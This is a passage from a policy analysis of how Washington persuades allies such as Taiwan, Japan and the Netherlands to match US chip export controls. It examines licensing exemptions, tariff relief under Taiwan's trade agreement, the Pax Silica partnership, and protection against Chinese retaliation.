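In an earlier case, the United States restricted exports to Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, including exports of some foreign-made goods. It exempted partners that had committed to similar controls in their own laws. The Department of Commerce (2022) added South Korea to the exempt countries that March, within weeks of the invasion. South Korea had a strong reason to commit, since its exporters would otherwise have needed American licences for some goods made in South Korea. But many countries were restricting trade with Russia because they opposed the war, so it is hard to tell how much the exemption mattered.

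The Dutch decision in September 2024 to take over the licensing of ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines is the clearest example of a link between a change in an ally's rules and an exemption. The Netherlands cited security, but the result was what an ally seeking an exemption would want, and it cost ASML little.

No ally in these cases gave up large sales to China to qualify for an exemption. Exemptions may be enough to persuade a government to adopt a control that it already favours or that costs its companies little. That is still useful for quantum computers and other technologies with small markets. There is much less reason to think exemptions would persuade the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China.

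### Relief from a burden Washington created

The rules that introduced License Exception IEC, the December 2024 exemptions and the AI chip tiers also imposed the licence requirements that these measures eased. Before September 2024, a Danish laboratory could buy the quantum equipment in question without the licence that BIS introduced that month. BIS gave exporters shipping to Denmark and similar countries until 5 November to comply. On 17 September, it made Denmark eligible for License Exception IEC for some of the items, so Danish buyers kept their existing access to those items.

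In the earlier inequality for an ally's decision, such an exemption mostly belongs in *qC*, the expected cost of controls that Washington imposes on an ally that stays out, and not in *T*, the incentive. Both terms are on the same side, so a government that cared only about money would value $1 billion of avoided costs as much as a $1 billion payment. But the exemption leaves the ally no better off than it was before the American rule, and the ally may resent having to change its law to get it.

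Exemptions have some value beyond undoing the damage. A Japanese toolmaker gains an advantage over competitors in countries that are not exempt. Its own government also decides on its sales, which may matter to ministers who have to defend a control at home. Since April 2026, an exempt company has also been less exposed to China's regulations against obeying foreign extraterritorial rules, although China could still retaliate against the company's government.

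### The value of an exemption that Washington can revoke

BIS can change these rules quickly because American law lets it issue them without prior notice or public comment. It amended the December 2024 rule about six weeks after issuing it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Some concessions also have a set expiry date. The December rule allowed companies from the United States and partner countries to keep having certain equipment parts made in China, but only until 31 December 2026. Congress could also remove exemptions, as the MATCH Act would for allies that do not match American controls.

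The risk of losing an exemption can greatly reduce its value. Suppose an exemption is worth *b* dollars at the end of each year, future money is discounted at an annual rate *r*, and each year there is a chance *h* that Washington permanently revokes the exemption before that year's benefit arrives. Its value today is:

$$V = b \times \frac{1-h}{r+h}$$

In a hypothetical example, an exemption that brings in $100 million a year, discounted at 5%, would be worth $2 billion today if it were certain to last forever. A 30% chance of revocation each year would reduce that to $200 million. If a formal agreement cut the chance to 5%, the value would rise to $950 million, even though the annual benefit stayed the same.

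The chance that the United States will withdraw a concession probably varies by concession. If BIS removed Japan from License Exception IEC, Japan could loosen its own controls in response, so both sides have a reason to keep the arrangement. Samsung and SK Hynix have less protection because their factories are already in China and cannot easily move. South Korea could still threaten to withhold cooperation on export controls, but that threat is stronger before it has adopted the controls Washington wants. An ally that changes its law in return for an exemption therefore has reason to ask for a commitment that the next administration can't easily withdraw.

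## Tariff relief and market access in return for matching controls

Licensing exemptions mostly protect trade that an ally already had. Access to the American market is worth much more, and since 2025 the Trump administration has used it to extract promises on many subjects, including export controls. Its main tool is the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), a bilateral deal in which the United States sets tariff terms and the partner makes trade and security commitments. Taiwan signed one in February 2026 with unusually detailed export control obligations. Within eight days, a Supreme Court ruling had ended the tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce.

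### What Taiwan and the United States agreed

The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on investment on 15 January 2026 and a trade agreement on 12 February. Because they have no formal diplomatic relations, their unofficial embassies, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), signed for them.

Under the memorandum, Taiwanese companies will invest $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan will provide guarantees to support up to $250 billion of corporate credit for further investment. In return, the United States caps certain tariffs on Taiwanese car parts and wood products at 15% and removes its metal tariffs on aircraft parts. These terms appear in *Implementing Certain Tariff-Related Elements of a Trade and Security Agreement* (2026), a notice from the U.S. Department of Commerce and the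 Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade deals. The notice put the tariff cuts into effect from 1 May.

Under the trade agreement, the United States would charge 15% in total on most other Taiwanese goods, including the ordinary duty, and would exempt some products from the extra tariff. According to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Taiwan would eliminate or reduce 99% of its tariff barriers. It also plans to facilitate purchases of $84.8 billion of American fuel, aircraft and equipment between 2025 and 2029.

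The 15% rate matters less to Taiwan than it seems because it applies only to traditional manufactures and farm products, which make up a little over 20% of Taiwan's exports to the United States. Chips and other electronics, which make up more than 70%, fall under a separate tariff law. Taiwan's cabinet gave these shares in a statement carried in 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026).

### Article 5.2

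The export control duties are in Article 5.2 of AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Nearly all of them use "shall", but they differ in how much they require.

| Paragraph | What Taiwan has to do | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep an effective control system, align with American controls in force, and ensure that nobody backfills or undermines them | Binding duty |
| 2 | Issue new rules to stop advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and other critical technologies from being diverted to "covered nations" | Binding duty |
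| 3 | Align its rules with American ones, particularly the foreign direct product rule for semiconductors | Binding duty |
| 4 | Set up administrative and criminal enforcement | Binding duty |
| 5 | Start legal reforms to allow catch-all controls for national security, and apply controls to intangible technology | Binding duty to start |
| 6 | Cooperate and consult on restricting dealings with companies and people on the Entity List and US sanctions lists | Promise to cooperate |

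The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A catch-all control lets a government require a licence for an item that isn't on a control list, because of who will use it or how. Intangible technology, such as know-how and software, can leave a country without passing through customs. The other four paragraphs of Article 5.2 cover matters such as keeping Chinese equipment out of telecoms networks and avoiding research agreements with governments of concern.

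Kevin Wolf found that the 2023 understanding with Japan and the Netherlands lacked an equivalent of the Entity List. Paragraph 6 is a step towards one, though it only promises talks. Taiwan's obligations are also public, so a legislature can debate them and outsiders can check whether Taiwan carries them out.

In *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*, the Taiwanese law professor Ching-Fu Lin argues that no earlier American trade agreement contains anything comparable. Lin writes that controls on Taiwanese chips have depended too heavily on one company, TSMC, obeying American law, and that the agreement would make both governments responsible for enforcement. Lin sees diversion as a weakness that Taiwan is well placed to fix. A few weeks after the signing, American prosecutors indicted three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, one of them based in its Taiwan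 office. The prosecutors allege a scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China through Southeast Asia.

The export control duties are looser than they sound, because the agreement doesn't define "align" and sets no deadline for any of the reforms. Other provisions do have deadlines. Taiwan has six months to accept cars built to American safety standards and three years to give migrant workers on distant-water fishing boats equal labour protection. The agreement also has no tribunal to settle disputes. A side that thinks the other has broken the agreement can act under its own law, after consulting "when practicable", so in practice Washington would decide whether Taiwan had aligned enough.

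Taiwan might lose few sales even if it complied fully, though its machine tool makers may have more to lose. The foreign direct product rule already covers TSMC's advanced chips, so a matching Taiwanese rule would forbid few sales that Washington doesn't already control. The same was true when the Dutch took over licensing of ASML's older machines. The agreement is therefore a poor test of whether lower tariffs could persuade an ally to give up a lot of business with China.

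### How the agreement links tariffs to controls

Under Article 5.4, when the United States considers tariff exceptions and other favourable treatment, it "will take into account" how Taiwan carries out its security commitments. It also "may" take Taiwan's cooperation into account in running its own export controls. That could help Taiwan, which lacks Japan's exemption from the December 2024 equipment rule. Taiwan's side of the bargain is mostly mandatory, but both clauses leave the reward to American discretion, and no clause offers a particular tariff cut in return for a particular control.

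Under the agreement, the United States may withdraw and reimpose its reciprocal tariff if Taiwan signs a new bilateral preferential trade deal, or a digital trade deal, with a covered nation. Lin calls these clauses a lock-in against economic integration with China. The agreement sets no specific penalty for failing to adopt export controls, which gives the United States only the general right to respond.

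### The tariff on chips

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In January 2026 Trump used it to impose a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced AI chips. A broad tariff on chips and the products that contain them would be far more serious for Taiwan, whose cabinet said in late November that Washington had not yet proposed one.

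In the January memorandum, the United States promises Taiwan preferential treatment in any such tariff. USTR says this treatment will take into account "Taiwan's economic and national security alignment" and its high-tech partnership with the United States. This is closer to a public offer of lower chip tariffs for security cooperation than anything in the trade agreement. But the memorandum is mainly about investment, and building chip factories in the United States probably does more to lower Taiwan's tariff rate than expanding Taiwan's export control list.

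A tariff on Taiwanese chips would also hurt the United States by raising prices for American companies building AI data centres, which have few other suppliers. *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the AI boom has made Taiwan more important to the United States while adding to worries about depending on it. The potential harm to the United States makes the tariff threat less credible, but Taiwan can't safely ignore it because most of its exports to the United States are at stake.

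### Export control clauses in other deals

Malaysia signed its own Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in October 2025. *United States and Malaysia Sign Reciprocal Trade Agreement*, a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, describes a commitment to cooperate on investment security and export controls. As described, the commitment does not require Malaysia to match American rules, although summaries can understate such clauses. USTR's fact sheet on the Taiwan deal describes stronger "economic and national security cooperation" but does not mention export controls.

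Japan and South Korea have signed even weaker technology agreements with the United States. The partners intend to align their regulatory approaches, speed up research and promote AI exports together, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Exports Included in Agreements with Japan and Korea*. These statements are general, and those about exports concern selling more AI technology, not withholding it.

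The strongest published clause on matching export controls binds Taiwan, where US law already covers the most important sales. Japan's technology agreement has no comparable clause, although Japan makes machines that the United States can't easily control by itself.

Tariff relief is a much more practical incentive for Taiwan and Japan, which negotiate their own tariffs and set their own export controls, than for the Netherlands. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may ship a machine to China, but the European Union negotiates tariffs for all its members. The Dutch therefore can't negotiate a lower tariff on their own, and a lower tariff for the EU would reward all 27 members for a sacrifice made mostly by the Netherlands.

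### The legal footing of the tariffs

Trump imposed the reciprocal tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president powers over trade and finance in a national emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled that those powers do not include imposing tariffs. Trump ended the emergency tariffs on 20 February 2026. The ruling did not affect tariffs under Section 232, so the cuts to them promised in the January memorandum were still possible.

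The administration has been rebuilding the rest of its tariffs under other laws, starting with a temporary 10% levy under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The US Court of International Trade declared that levy unlawful too, according to JETRO's *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), but WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reports that the levy was still in place as its July expiry date approached.

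The United States then turned to Section 301 of the same act, which allows tariffs against unfair trade practices after an investigation. On 24 July, new duties of 10% to 12.5% took effect on 60 economies that, in Washington's view, had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour (Hsiao 2026, *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*). Taiwan's rate was 10%, as USTR had proposed in June, when it also proposed 12.5% for Japan and South Korea. Taiwan's government attributed its proposed rate to its trade agreement, according to Washinmura's *Executive Yuan* (2026).

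That advantage was tied to bans on goods made with forced labour, not to export controls. USTR proposed the lower rate for economies that had agreed to ban such imports or already had partial bans, according to American Action Forum's *The New Section 301 Tariff Regime*. Taiwan had promised a ban in a different article of the agreement.

On 25 November USTR completed a second set of investigations, into excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) gives the proposed rates.

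| Economy | Proposed tariff | Published export control commitment in its recent deal |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 15% | Detailed binding duties, not in force by late May |
| Japan | 15% | General statements on technology |
| South Korea | 15% | General statements on technology |
| Malaysia | 18% | Promise to cooperate |

Taiwan got the same tariff rate as South Korea, although one would expect it to get a better rate if Washington were trading tariff cuts for export controls. Taiwan's commitments may still have helped, since it started from a worse position. Its reciprocal tariff had been 20%, and the deal put it on an equal footing with Japan and South Korea, according to the WTO Center's *US, Taiwan finalise deal to cut tariffs, boost purchases of US goods*. But the deal also included half a trillion dollars of investment and credit support, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement,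 if any, came from Article 5.2.

The new rates aren't final. USTR is taking public comments until 5 January 2027 and will hold hearings from 25 January. It has proposed a 25% fallback rate for Taiwan and South Korea, which it could impose if it is dissatisfied with consultations and related commitments. If "related commitments" includes Article 5.2, a specific tariff penalty would back the export control obligations for the first time.

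### Whether Taiwan's agreement is in force

Taiwan's legislature must review the agreement before it takes effect, and officials had expected it to start in March, according to the Taipei Times (2026). After the Supreme Court's ruling, the government was waiting for Washington to clarify the agreement's status (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026)). In late May the U.S. Department of Commerce and USTR were carrying out the investment memorandum but not the trade agreement, because the agreement had not entered into force. In its November statement, Taiwan's cabinet still described the agreement only as signed and spoke of consolidating its negotiators' gains.

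The document with the investment pledges has led to tariff cuts, but the one with the export control obligations has not taken effect. It is therefore still unclear whether Washington will lower tariffs in return for export controls, as it has for investment.

The delay has benefited some Taiwanese exporters, who since July have faced a total tariff of 10% on ordinary goods, compared with 15% under the agreement. Taiwan's main reason to ratify now is to avoid the possible consequences of not ratifying.

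### A benefit, or a threat withdrawn?

Washington raised its tariffs on Taiwan in 2025 and then offered to lower them, partly in exchange for cooperation. Whether that counts as a benefit depends on whether the lower rate is compared with the rate before or after the increase. For example, a Taiwanese product with an ordinary American duty of 3% would have faced a total of 23% after the increase, assuming that the 20% reciprocal tariff came on top of the ordinary duty.

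| Situation | Total duty | Cost on $100 of goods |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2025 | 3% | $3 |
| With the 20% reciprocal tariff | 23% | $23 |
| Under the agreement | 15% | $15 |
| Since 24 July 2026 | 10% | $10 |

Measured against the reciprocal tariff, the agreement saves the importer $8. Measured against the years before it, the agreement costs $12 more.

There is a reasonable case for the first baseline. A government weighing an offer cares about what will happen if it refuses, and the 2025 tariffs hit dozens of countries regardless of their export controls. CFR describes the trade deficit as the tariffs' sole rationale. If Taiwan would have faced the 20% tariff even with perfect export controls, then relief from it was worth having, and Washington wasn't punishing Taiwan for what it sold to China.

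That defence is weaker when refusing can raise the tariff. A 25% fallback rate for countries with unsatisfactory commitments looks much more like a threat. In the inequality for an ally's decision, relief from a tariff that would have existed anyway belongs in *T*, while relief from one that Washington would impose because the ally refused belongs in *qC*, like most licensing exemptions. Both kinds of relief count equally when the ally decides whether to sign, but it might behave differently afterwards depending on which kind it received.

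A country that makes concessions to escape a tariff shows that tariffs work on it, and has to worry about the next one. Japan already had a trade deal with the Trump administration when the July 2026 duties arrived, and it objected to them. Australia's trade minister called them "completely unjustified" (AP's *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor* (2026)). Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, says its own agreement was meant to stabilise trade after the United States raised tariffs, which suggests that it saw the deal as a way to limit damage. CFR also expects the American trade deficit with Taiwan to grow, which would give a future president the original reason to raise Taiwan's tariff again.

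The baseline also affects how long a promise lasts, because an ally that adopts controls to escape a tariff has less reason to keep them once the tariff disappears. The Supreme Court's ruling provided a partial test by removing the emergency tariffs but leaving those under Section 232. The memorandum, whose concessions concerned Section 232, went ahead. Chuang reported in *Supreme Court ruling stalls Taiwan-US trade deal, zero-tariff car imports in limbo* that the trade agreement, whose concessions concerned the emergency tariffs, had stalled. Other factors may also have contributed, since the agreement needed legislative review and covered politically sensitive subjects such as pork imports. But the penalty for a trade pact with China was the return of "the applicable reciprocal tariff rate", which no longer existed after the ruling.

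To offer allies better terms than they had before 2025, Washington would have to cut its ordinary duties, which the president can't do without authority from Congress. The Taiwan agreement leaves those duties in place even for products it exempts from the extra tariff. Cassidy Levy Kent's *US Agreement with Cambodia to Enhance Certainty, Enforcement in Bilateral Trade* finds the same limit in the Cambodian agreement, where the American concessions apply only to the emergency tariffs. At best, an administration acting alone can return an ally to roughly where it stood before the tariffs began. The preferential treatment for chips is relief from a broad tariff that the United States hasn't yet imposed.

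### The WTO's equal-treatment rule

Selective tariff cuts appear to break a basic WTO rule, most-favoured-nation treatment. A member that gives one trading partner a lower tariff has to give it to every other member too. Free trade agreements are exempt only if they remove duties on substantially all trade between the parties. A deal that leaves a 15% American tariff on most ordinary Taiwanese goods falls far short of that requirement.

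The usual defence is the WTO's national security exception, which lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. The United States has long maintained that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels disagreed in 2022 and rejected this defence of American steel and aluminium tariffs. Washington appealed, but the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings have no binding force.

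The exception is a much better defence of export controls than of the tariffs used to obtain them. Refusing to sell China a machine for making advanced chips is obviously connected to security, but charging Malaysia 18% and Taiwan 15% on the same piece of furniture is not, and the official reason for those rates is industrial overcapacity. Taiwan has a similar problem justifying the lower tariffs it promised to American exporters of goods such as ketchup and peanuts.

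In practice, nobody can force Washington to stop. The objection matters more to allies because they rely on WTO rules for protection against larger economies. It also weakens their position if China restricts their trade on its own security grounds.

### A deal without Congress

Either side can end the Taiwan agreement with six months' notice, but the United States has little need to. Article 7.4 allows both parties to impose additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade, protect economic or national security, or "for other similar reasons". A US president could therefore raise tariffs on Taiwan without leaving the agreement or, arguably, breaking it.

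Congress has not approved these deals. Some members have questioned whether the administration can make them without congressional approval, according to Cassidy Levy Kent. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, maintains that it can. His office calls the Cambodian agreement "legally binding", but a president who created a tariff by proclamation can usually change it the same way.

The deals have been more durable than this suggests. The administration could have treated its promises as void when the emergency tariffs ended. Instead, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Econbrowser's *Enhancing Affordability, Trump Style* (2026), it is designing the new Section 301 tariffs to keep the total within the levels agreed in each deal. Section 301 requires an investigation, public comments and a formal finding, so a later president would find it somewhat harder to impose such tariffs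 quickly.

This shows that the deals can survive a court defeat under the president who made them, but the next president may not want them. Raising tariffs would take away what the ally had been promised, and abolishing them for everyone would leave the ally no better off than countries that had promised nothing. The ally's commitments are harder to reverse. Once Taiwan has passed a law on catch-all controls, trained officials to enforce it and prosecuted people under it, repealing the law would be difficult and would cause a dispute with Washington.

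An ally can reduce this risk by insisting on tariff relief first. Washington originally wanted to cut its tariffs on Taiwan only after Taiwan's legislature had approved the agreement. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun told reporters after the signing that Taiwan's negotiators had objected and the United States had agreed to act sooner (Taiwan News). The U.S. Supreme Court ruled the following week, before Taiwan's legislature had begun its review.

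## Protecting allies against retaliation: minerals, investment and joint response

A lower US tariff helps an ally's exporters, but it doesn't protect the ally's factories if China stops selling them minerals or components. In 2024 Washington wanted Japan to restrict maintenance of Japanese chipmaking machines in China. That would have required a major overhaul of Japan's export controls, which cover transfers of technology abroad but not the services of Japanese engineers. Even so, *Expanding the US-Japan economic security partnership* (Searight, 2024) called Japan's concern about Chinese retaliation the biggest obstacle to closer alignment, because Japanese industry remained vulnerable to a cutoff of critical minerals.

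Washington can reduce that concern by helping allies find other suppliers before China retaliates, compensating them for the damage afterwards, or threatening joint countermeasures to deter China. In the inequality for an ally's decision, *p* is the added chance of retaliation and *R* is what retaliation would cost the ally. Finding other suppliers lowers *R*, and a credible threat lowers *p*. Compensation doesn't change the total damage, but Washington bears part of the cost.

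### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The main American effort to build other sources of supply is Pax Silica, a partnership the State Department launched in December 2025. It covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, factories and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its declaration at the launch (the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea), and 25 had signed by August 2026. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also lists the Netherlands as a founder, but the Dutch attended the launch without signing.

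The Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Union joined Pax Silica in June 2026. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* reports that Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state behind the initiative, expected Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama to follow. Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan are large mineral producers, so they could add to the supply from outside China.

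The declaration is about a page long, and NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints it in full. Its signatories "encourage" partnerships, "seek" ways to secure supply chains and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology, but they accept no targets, deadlines or spending commitments.

They also accept no duty to control exports. The closest they come is endorsing "coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies" on sensitive technologies. The word "respective" lets each country keep its existing policies, so a government can sign without adding any machines to its control list. Taiwan's obligations under Article 5.2 of its trade agreement are far stricter.

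The declaration is just as vague about what help a member can expect if China retaliates. It refers to reducing "coercive dependencies", and members intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against other countries' non-market practices. It does not oblige anyone to help a member whose imports China has cut off.

Pax Silica is therefore a weak incentive to adopt matching controls, since members can get its benefits without adopting any. In March, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described it as a reversal of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, because it promises partners access to the full range of American AI technology and had so far attached no licensing requirements. The lack of conditions probably helped recruitment, since the 25 governments that signed within nine months would have been unlikely to do so that quickly if each had first had to change its export laws.

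Ten members of Pax Silica went a little further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. They also agreed on a definition of sensitive technologies that covers know-how and production processes as well as goods, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). A common definition would be a useful first step towards a common control list, but the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations. The Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the governments whose cooperation matters most to American chip controls, did not sign it, although it is the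 part of Pax Silica most closely related to those controls.

The San Francisco Declaration doesn't name China, but *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of forming an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain.

### Why the Netherlands signed

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 23 June 2026, during a trip made mainly to lobby against the MATCH Act. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) gives mostly economic reasons for joining and does not mention export controls. The government expected more financing for AI, more high-tech jobs and a stronger trading position, as well as greater resilience "from critical raw materials to the finished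 product".

The Netherlands waited six months so that it could join Pax Silica with European partners, according to Gore-Langton's *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026). The European Commission signed for the whole EU the same week (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Moving as a group makes it harder for Beijing to single out one member. This matters to the Dutch because, as CSIS points out, EU countries still write and enforce their own export controls, which leaves the Netherlands exposed to retaliation on its own when it restricts exports.

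Gore-Langton adds that the Dutch cabinet hoped to look like a reliable partner and so convince Congress that ASML's existing restrictions were enough. If so, the Netherlands was using its membership as an argument against further controls. Washington may still benefit from having the Dutch take part when members discuss technology security, but it did not get any new restriction on ASML in return.

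### The money behind the declaration

In March 2026 Helberg said the United States would put $250 million into an investment consortium for energy and critical minerals. The other participants would include the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and two state-owned investors, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). Three days later the State Department announced a Pax Silica Fund of the same size for minerals, infrastructure and factories that support the supply of chips. The department said it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the money, according to a statement quoted in LatestLY's *US State Department Launches New USD 250 Million Pax Silica Fund*.

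| Sum | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | American contribution to the Pax Silica Fund | Announced in March 2026, with no confirmed spending by mid-November |
| Up to $1 trillion | Total assets that the consortium's members manage | Not a pledge to Pax Silica |
| Up to $50 million | Grant for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama | Applications closed in August, with no confirmed award by mid-November |

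The trillion-dollar figure is the easiest to misread because it counts all the assets these investors manage, most of which will be invested elsewhere. Bureaucracy Times searched public records but could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the State Department had spent.

Even if the department spends all of it, $250 million is less than the price of ASML's most expensive machine. According to figures Searight cites, Japan alone planned to spend 3.9 trillion yen (about $25.7 billion) on its chip industry between 2022 and 2025, roughly a hundred times as much. The American money could matter if it drew private investors into projects they would otherwise consider too risky, which seems to be the plan. But an ally deciding whether to risk its access to Chinese minerals this year can't count on mines that investors may finance later.

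The Panama project would combine customs declarations with shipping records to identify suspicious cargo and speed up trusted shipments. It might help catch smuggled chips, but it would not replace anything that China stopped selling.

American industrial policy has sometimes worked against this kind of cooperation. A 2022 law gave American buyers of electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500, but one condition favoured battery minerals from the United States and its free trade partners. That left out the European Union and, at first, Japan. Searight writes that such measures alarmed allies, who saw the United States becoming more protectionist while it asked them to build supply chains together.

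### How quickly allies can replace Chinese supplies

Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals for longer than most countries. China cut off rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands, and Japan responded by finding other suppliers, recycling more and developing technologies that needed less of them. According to Searight, China's share of Japan's rare earth supply fell from nearly 90% in 2010 to 60% in 2023.

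The share of Japan's rare earths that comes from China fell by about 30 percentage points in 13 years. At that pace, it would still be about 30% in 2036. By contrast, Honda began cutting output in North America within weeks of China's ban on Nexperia's exports in October 2025. The objection that mines and factories take years while retaliation takes days therefore holds for any ally that starts building after the trouble begins.

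That is a weaker objection to starting early, because an ally can benefit long before it becomes independent of China. The first tonnes from elsewhere can go to the users that a shortage would hurt most. Japan gets 40% of its supply from countries other than China, which could keep some essential factories running through a cutoff that would have stopped nearly all of them in 2010. That depends on which metals make up the 40%, since a surplus of one rare earth can't replace another.

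Some alternatives are also much faster to build than mines. TSMC and its Japanese partners took less than two years to build a factory in Kyushu for older types of chip, with large subsidies from the Japanese government. Tan suggests that allies could jointly pay for plants to assemble and test chips, steps that Nexperia relied on China for. Pax Silica is mainly about advanced AI, but Tan thinks it could cover ordinary chips just as easily.

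Joint investment would also reduce the disadvantage of going first. A country that moves its supply chain out of China on its own pays more and may lose access to the Chinese market, while its competitors keep buying cheaply. If several countries move together, none falls behind the others. Tan acknowledges that taxpayers may object to subsidising factories abroad, but notes that joint investment has worked in aviation.

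Stockpiles can cover some of the time before new supplies arrive. European carmakers needed about three months to find a way around the Nexperia shortage, so a three-month stock of the right components would have carried them through most of it. But it is hard to know which components to store. Few carmakers would have guessed in early 2025 that a shortage of cheap transistors would stop their factories, and a stockpile of rare earths would not have helped.

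The harder problem for prevention is the cost of keeping alternative suppliers in business when China isn't restricting exports. China suspended its October 2025 mineral controls within weeks. A mine that looked profitable during the dispute might have looked like a bad investment by the end of the year, because buyers could again get cheaper Chinese material. Allied governments would have to guarantee prices or purchases for years, including years without Chinese restrictions. The Pax Silica declaration mentions protecting private investment from dumping and state-backed overcapacity, but doesn't say who would pay.

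Allies still depend on China for minerals. SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026), from the European arm of the chip equipment industry's trade association, reported in June that China was tightening exports of gallium and germanium and that its licensing was changing European supplies. The EU joined Pax Silica the same month, though there is no evidence that one caused the other.

### Paying for the damage afterwards

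An ally worried about retaliation next year might prefer a promise of compensation to a share in a future mine, but Pax Silica makes no such promise. Its declaration does not mention compensation, and the State Department described its fund as a way to support new supply, not to compensate companies that have lost business.

One reason to avoid a standing compensation fund is that its managers would have to decide what counts as retaliation for an export control. China often gives other reasons for its measures, and its motive for stopping Nexperia's exports is still disputed. A fund that required proof of China's motives might spend years in litigation while factories stood idle.

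A fund could avoid that argument by paying automatically, for example whenever Chinese shipments of a listed mineral to a member fell by half for a month. But it would then also pay for cuts unrelated to technology export controls, such as when a flood closed a Chinese mine or China punished Japan for remarks about Taiwan.

The fund's managers would also have to decide whom to pay. The Nexperia dispute was between China and the Netherlands and also involved an American rule, but it stopped production at a Japanese company's factory in Mexico. Compensating only Dutch companies would leave out some of the businesses that suffered most, but if the fund covered everyone who could trace a loss to the missing chips, nobody could estimate its liabilities in advance.

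Compensating allies for Chinese retaliation could be expensive. In the earlier invented example, retaliation would cost an ally $10 billion, so covering half the damage would mean paying $5 billion. But if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all adopted the same controls at American request, China might well retaliate against all three at once. If each suffered the same damage, Washington would owe $15 billion, 60 times the size of the announced Pax Silica Fund. An ordinary insurer can rely on most of its customers not having a fire in the same week, but a single decision in Beijing could cause all the losses Washington had agreed to cover.

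Congress would also have to provide the money. An administration can announce a fund, as the State Department did in March, but an ally would be foolish to adopt a costly control in return for money that a later Congress might refuse to appropriate. Loans or guarantees would be easier to finance than grants. They would help a sound company survive a few months without Chinese components, but would do little for a company that lost its Chinese customers permanently.

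### Existing tools for a joint response

If China expected several large economies to respond together whenever it punished one of them, it might not retaliate, and nobody would need compensation. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created its Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion, which members can use to share warnings and discuss a joint response. Tan writes that it was meant partly for cases like Nexperia, but it does not oblige any member to act.

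Its membership also fits the chip industry poorly. Japan, Germany and the United States belong to the G7, but South Korea and Taiwan do not, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU. Searight proposed "G7 Plus" agreements on coercion and export controls that would include other advanced economies. Combining the two subjects makes sense because a country would know what protection it was getting when it agreed to a control.

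The EU has a stronger tool, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, to force the EU or a member state to change a policy. A Chinese embargo meant to make the Netherlands drop a licence requirement would be a clear example. The Commission investigates, then the member states vote by qualified majority on whether coercion has taken place, so no single government can block the decision. If talks fail, the EU can impose tariffs or restrict the country's access to investment, services and public contracts.

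The procedure can be too slow to prevent the harm it is meant to address. The investigation can take four months, and member states then have about two months to decide. If the Commission had begun investigating when China stopped Nexperia's exports in October 2025, and the process had taken the full time allowed, the vote could have come as late as April 2026. Carmakers had found a way around the shortage by January. The EU can choose to move faster, and the instrument's existence may deter China, but it did not prevent the export stop.

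### An automatic response in the Nexperia case

Tan proposes a faster method, a "collective trigger" that allies would announce before China acts. In Tan's alternative history, once the Dutch government has moved against Nexperia's management, the United States and its allies threaten to respond together if Beijing stops exports of finished Nexperia chips. Each member would restrict its own exports of goods that China needs and can't easily replace, such as computer-controlled machine tools, chemical precursors and aircraft manufacturing parts. Beijing weighs the benefit of pressuring the Dutch against the harm to its factories if several countries cut off supplies, and decides not to stop the chip exports.

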